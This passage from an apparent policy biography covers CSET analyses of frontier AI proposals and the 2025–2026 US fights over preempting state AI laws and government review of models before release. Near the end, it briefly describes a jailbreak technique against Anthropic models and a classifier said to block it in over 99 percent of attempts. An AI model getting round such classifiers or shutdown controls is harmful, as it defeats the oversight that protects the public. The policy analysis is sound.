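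The derived questions restate these duties as assumptions. The audit requirement works only if there are auditors with enough skill and access. Primary oversight is harder to classify because the bill gave duties to both companies and the state. CSET's four authors assign it to the state because California would have issued guidance, run shared infrastructure and enforced the law.

SB-1047 is the only one of the five that depends on a "kill switch", meaning that a developer can shut a model down completely and a computing provider can cut a customer off completely. A developer can stop the copies on its own machines but not a stolen copy on someone else's, so a full shutdown, and therefore SB-1047, also depends on preventing theft. The authors note in an appendix that assumptions can rely on one another in this way, but they leave a fuller analysis for later work.

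The shutdown rule can also be read as a condition rather than a prediction. Wiener could have thought that developers had no reliable off switch in 2024 and wanted the law to make them build one. The authors acknowledge a similar ambiguity in several other assumptions, since the proposals seldom make clear whether a condition already holds or has to hold later.

### What the proposals have in common

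These are the main counts:

| Assumption | Proposals |
|---|---:|
| Risk management frameworks or standards are necessary | 5 |
| Developers, users and government need to share information | 5 |
| Company disclosures about AI development are useful | 5 |
| Government should do most of the oversight | 4 |
| Government has the staff and capacity for technical tasks | 4 |
| Outside auditors exist and can do the work | 4 |
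| Developers can put high-level guidance into practice | 4 |
| Compliance mechanisms are necessary | 4 |
| Tracking frontier risks before they cause harm is effective | 4 |
| Incident reporting frameworks are necessary | 3 |
| Preventing the theft or leak of models is effective | 3 |
| Developers can fully shut down a model | 1 |

The proposals agree much less on techniques. Apart from tracking risks early, no technique appears in more than three proposals. Watermarking or other ways to show where content came from, tracing harms back to an AI system, and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power each appear in two or three. OpenAI's proposal is also the only one that leaves most oversight to industry, and the only one that concentrates on managing risks at deployment. The civil society and academic proposals cover development too.

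The authors conclude that people who fear the same thing may still want different laws. The academic proposal and SB-1047 both deal with catastrophic risk, but the academics suggested licences for some models and SB-1047 had none. The authors also conclude that a government can prepare before it chooses a proposal. For example, better channels for sharing information would help all five proposals, so money spent on them is unlikely to be wasted. The authors warn that several laws together could overburden the same few auditors and experts.

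The second lesson is more useful, but the counts behind it call for some caution because the proposals date from 2023 and 2024 and were partly obsolete by publication. By then, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on aligning AI systems with human intentions, and California had passed a narrower frontier AI law, SB-53. The authors respond that assumptions last longer than details, and the continuing need for workable risk frameworks supports their view. Newer proposals would be a better test.

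The threshold for calling an assumption shared, two proposals out of five, is also low. Narayanan and her coauthors chose it because they had so few cases, and they recommend a higher one for larger sets. More importantly, they count a proposal only if it addresses a point, and they say that silence is not disagreement. The civil society and academic proposals don't discuss model theft, for example, perhaps because their writers thought it less important or far from being solved. The senators' framework is much shorter than the rest, so it had less room to cover each point. The scattered results on techniques are therefore weak evidence of disagreement.

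The wording of the categories also matters, because "information sharing" could cover almost any proposal, while "watermarking" is a specific tool. OpenAI's proposal counts towards company disclosures because OpenAI suggested publicly documenting its models and creating a way to tell other AI developers about flaws, although it did not specifically mention disclosures to government. Some of the unanimity would probably disappear if the categories specified who must disclose what to whom.

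The assumption about outside auditors is easier to check against events. In 2025, the four authors cited research on auditors' lack of independence and on poorly scoped audit standards. Outside testing has since become a normal part of comparisons of AI companies. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its varied work with external testers. As of late 2026, the assumption looks partly true. Some leading developers give outsiders access, but voluntary testing is weaker than the audit SB-1047 would have required, with a report to the attorney general. Four of the five proposals need auditors who can also examine less willing companies.

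## 2025 and 2026: public arguments about federal and state AI rules

From January 2025, Narayanan also commented on AI policy under the new Trump administration, in op-eds and in the press. Much of her commentary is about whether the federal government should stop states from making their own AI rules.

### A forecast and a summit in early 2025

On 7 January 2025, about two weeks before Trump returned to office, the news outlet GZERO Media published experts' expectations for the year in *5 AI trends to watch in 2025* (Nover, 2025). Narayanan expected lighter AI regulation than under Biden but no major shift. She thought the new administration would keep promoting AI safety, strengthening the domestic AI industry and maintaining US leadership. She also asked whether Trump would keep supporting H-1B visas, which let US employers hire foreign workers for specialist jobs, since some of his allies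 said the visas took jobs from Americans.

Her forecast was right about industry and leadership, which were central to the plan the White House published that July. The part about safety looked wrong within weeks, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. It has looked somewhat better since 2026, when the administration began reviewing powerful models before their release, though mainly out of concern about hacking.

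Narayanan's first op-ed of the period, written with CSET colleagues Mia Hoffmann and Owen J. Daniels, was "Will the Paris artificial intelligence summit set a unified approach or just be another conference?" The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published it on 6 February 2025. It discussed the upcoming AI Action Summit and its aim of a shared and effective framework for governing AI, according to CSET's 2025 notice of the op-ed.

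The Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February, drew participants from more than 100 countries and ended with a loose joint statement. The statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, is mostly about AI in the public interest, narrowing digital divides and the UN's development goals. It did not set a unified approach, because two leading AI countries, the United States and the United Kingdom, refused to sign. Vice-President J.D. Vance criticised excessive regulation in his speech there and argued for more attention to AI's opportunities, according to the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*. The European Policy Centre, in *The Paris Summit*, found no substantial commitments on safety, the subject for which governments had started these summits at Bletchley Park in 2023.

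### The ten-year ban on state AI rules

In the United States, the more consequential dispute was over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In spring 2025, a House committee put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. Under the Senate's version, states that kept regulating AI could lose their share of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure and rural internet, according to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute that opposed the ban.

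Ji, Venkatram and Narayanan argued against the Senate proposal in The Hill on 19 June 2025. They warned that a ban would undermine efforts to strengthen American AI innovation and national security, according to CSET's notice, *States are regulating AI when Congress won't. Don't take away their power* (2025). Supporters of the ban were also appealing to innovation, which made this an unusual argument against it.

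The supporters complained mainly about the number of state laws. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that states and localities had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in less than six months, and that conflicting laws hurt small businesses most. For example, a company with 20 staff that sells hiring software in 12 states might have to pay a lawyer to read 12 statutes, while a large competitor already has several lawyers on staff. Richards also argued that a pause would give Congress time to write one national law.

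Supporters of the moratorium denied that it would leave people unprotected. The R Street Institute, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, pointed out that states could still use their laws on civil rights, defective products and deceptive business practices. That is a good reply to the claim that AI companies would be above the law, but these laws mostly work after someone is harmed. If an insurer's model wrongly rejected claims from disabled customers, a customer could still sue for discrimination. But a state could not enforce a new AI law that required the insurer to test the model for this fault before using it. The Brennan Center objected that Congress had no plan to replace such rules with federal ones.

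On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban after a compromise that would have cut it to five years collapsed, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center recounts in *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). More than 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban. Senators were less united than the vote suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. There is no evidence that the op-ed changed any votes.

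### The AI Action Plan

Three weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which revived the threat to state funding in a milder form. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding on grants. In Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025), Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, called this a workaround for the failed ban.

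In the same article, Narayanan approved of the plan's proposals for the Departments of Labor and Commerce to help states identify workers displaced by AI, pay for training and pilot rapid retraining. But she warned that the plan "risks chilling" state activity that protects national security and strengthens the domestic AI industry. Her examples of such activity were developing the workforce, giving small businesses fair access to computing power, and creating institutions for sharing information about new AI risks.

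Her examples help explain how someone could defend state action on grounds of innovation and security. But most are services rather than restrictions. A state can train workers and lend computing time to small firms without regulating anyone, so a supporter of the plan could reply that it doesn't threaten such work.

The third example, a state centre that collects reports of AI failures, is harder to dismiss. If reporting is voluntary, the centre is a service, but it may receive few reports. Requiring companies to report would create a regulation that a federal agency might count against the state. Legislators who don't know how the agency will decide may drop the idea to protect a grant. This uncertainty could discourage states even if no agency ever withheld any money, though Narayanan did not name a state that had already backed down.

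### The executive order against state laws

Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order does not itself cancel any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Trump instead told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

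- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in federal court, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states.
- **Funding.** Agencies were to take steps to withhold broadband grants and other money from states with "onerous" AI laws.
- **Guidance.** Agencies were to explain how existing federal statutes apply to AI, which could give the government new grounds for saying that a state law conflicts with federal law.

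The order also called for Congress to pass a national law, which matters most because a president has limited power to override state laws. The Brennan Center argued in *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) that the Constitution gives a president no power to preempt state AI laws by executive order and that Congress had not delegated any. A lawsuit therefore succeeds only if a judge finds a particular state law invalid. A state that wins can keep its law, but it may have spent years defending it or lost money in the meantime.

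In *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, the R Street Institute defended the order as an attempt to do what the administration could in the short term while Congress failed to agree on a national framework. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, criticized the administration for attacking state laws well before a durable federal framework existed.

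Venkatram, Narayanan and Ji joined this debate in The National Interest on 29 January 2026. According to CSET's notice, *The Complicated Politics of Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), they analysed the order's attempt to limit state regulation and the legal, political and governance problems it creates.

### The White House framework and the state of preemption

On 20 March 2026, the White House released a non-binding National Policy Framework setting out what it wanted from Congress in a national AI law. The framework has more than two dozen recommendations on child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness, but no details on how to turn them into legislation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). The recommendations include "targeted" preemption and warnings against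 vague standards and open-ended liability, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) explain in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

The Foundation for American Innovation welcomed the White House's AI framework in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026). The foundation wrote that, after the fight over the moratorium, people had come to agree that Congress should not preempt state laws without replacing them with a national framework, and that the White House had begun to say what that national framework might contain.

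In *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that the replacement was too weak because general-purpose models would have no dedicated regulator, only industry-led standards that companies could abandon. The center did not say who should fill the gap, but it recommended a recent CSET report for testing the assumptions behind competing proposals. Based on the center's description, that report is almost certainly *AI Governance at the Frontier*.

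CSET also published an early analysis of the framework and the prospects for legislation. Narayanan's biography page links to it, which suggests she was involved, but CSET credits it there only to "CSET researchers", so none of its conclusions can safely be attributed to her.

State AI law was still in force and in use in September 2026. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken California's AI safety law by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). By then, the 2025 ban had failed, the executive order had left state laws on the books, and the March framework was still only advice to Congress. Stronger preemption requires an act of Congress or a series of court victories.

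### What innovation is for

Narayanan's article with Matthias Oschinski, who writes about AI and work, moves from who should regulate AI to why it should be regulated. Newsweek published it online on 20 April 2026 and in print in May. CSET gives the online title as *Stop Asking Whether to Regulate AI* (2026), and the print title is *The Benefits of a Guiding Hand* (Oschinski and Narayanan, 2026).

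They reject the choice between innovation and regulation. They argue that innovation is a means, and that its value depends on what it produces. They think almost everyone wants higher living standards, lasting growth and workers who share in the gains. The better question, in their view, is "What are we innovating for—and for whom?" They consider that question most urgent in the labour market, where four decades of rising inequality and a shrinking share of income for workers show what can happen when technology leaves people behind. They add that design choices made about AI now will be hard to reverse.

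Their example is a language model that a company could use in two ways. The company could automate customer service jobs, cut staff and pass the savings to shareholders. Or it could give staff the model as a tool for routine queries, leaving them more time for complicated ones, which would improve both the jobs and the service.

A hypothetical company has 100 agents who each work 35 hours a week. They spend half their time on routine queries and half on 3,000 complicated ones, which take 35 minutes each. If the model takes over all the routine work, the company can dismiss 50 agents and give customers the same service, or keep all 100 and spend 70 minutes on each complicated query. A company that cares only about profit will keep the extra 50 if the better service brings in more than their salaries cost. Often it won't, and then the company needs another reason to keep them.

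Oschinski and Narayanan want governance to help supply that reason, but critics doubt that governments can do it well. A government would have to know which uses of a fast-changing technology will prove good, and it usually knows less about them than the companies do. It might subsidise a "helpful" tool that staff dislike, or protect jobs that customers no longer need. In *Rejecting AI Planning*, the Cicero Institute argues that an AI law risks being out of date almost as soon as it passes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute testified at the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that Europe's approach had devastated its digital economy and that paperwork favours large companies, which can afford it.

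The authors reply that "well-designed" governance steers innovation in socially useful directions without suppressing it. The aim is reasonable, but the reply assumes that governments can design such rules and keep them current, which is much of what the critics dispute. A stronger defence is that governments already influence the choice. If a tax code treats spending on software more generously than wages, for example, it favours replacing staff, and a government could correct that without predicting which products will succeed. The case for picking particular uses of AI is weaker. The contrast is also slightly oversimplified, because a company in a competitive market may have to pass some of its savings on to customers as lower prices.

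### How the government clears frontier models

Narayanan's latest press comments appeared in TechCrunch on 9 July 2026. According to CSET's notice, *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), the article was about the lack of transparency in how the US government evaluates advanced AI models and approves their public release. It discussed Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, apparently a name for the GPT-5.6 model that OpenAI released that day.

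The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does much of this testing. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements gave the institute no power to stop a release.

In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most capable models for a cybersecurity review. The government would get access up to 30 days before a model's planned release to other trusted partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Officials worried about models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help. This review was voluntary too, and OpenAI agreed to take part, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government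 review its AI models before release*.

In practice, companies had less choice, as that same month the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them. According to Techopedia, Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was and said that researchers could get the same behaviour from other companies' models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a retrained classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests. CAISI checked that the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99 percent of attempts.

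That figure is more informative than most of what the public learned about these decisions, but it doesn't show whether the model was safe enough. If exactly 1 percent of attempts succeed and each is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A company may catch a persistent attacker long before the hundredth attempt, so the real risk could be much lower. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know how much damage one success could do and what rate the government considered acceptable.

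In late June, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman against a public release without prior approval. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of vetted customers. The government lifted the limits 12 days later, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

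Officials and outsiders described this process differently. A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI approval or clearance, saying the company needed none, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported warning. By the official's account, the government also has no decision to explain. The newsletter Hyperdimensional complained in *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to release a model. OpenAI said the government had not yet finished the release standards that Trump's order called for.

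Mandatory testing might not solve the problem. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to make CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. If four models arrived in a month and CAISI had staff to test two, the other two could be released untested. Most of the proposals in *AI Governance at the Frontier* also depend on the government having enough technical staff.

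Public statements after the TechCrunch article revealed little more. On the day of the release, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). In September, he called the voluntary review of Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for its hacking abilities, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Neither remark identified the tests, the changes or the result that would have kept a model off the market. The complaint about Astra under California's law also concerned missing information, namely OpenAI's own risk assessments. If Congress preempted such laws without adding its own disclosure rule, the public could know even less about how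 companies and officials decide that a model is ready.
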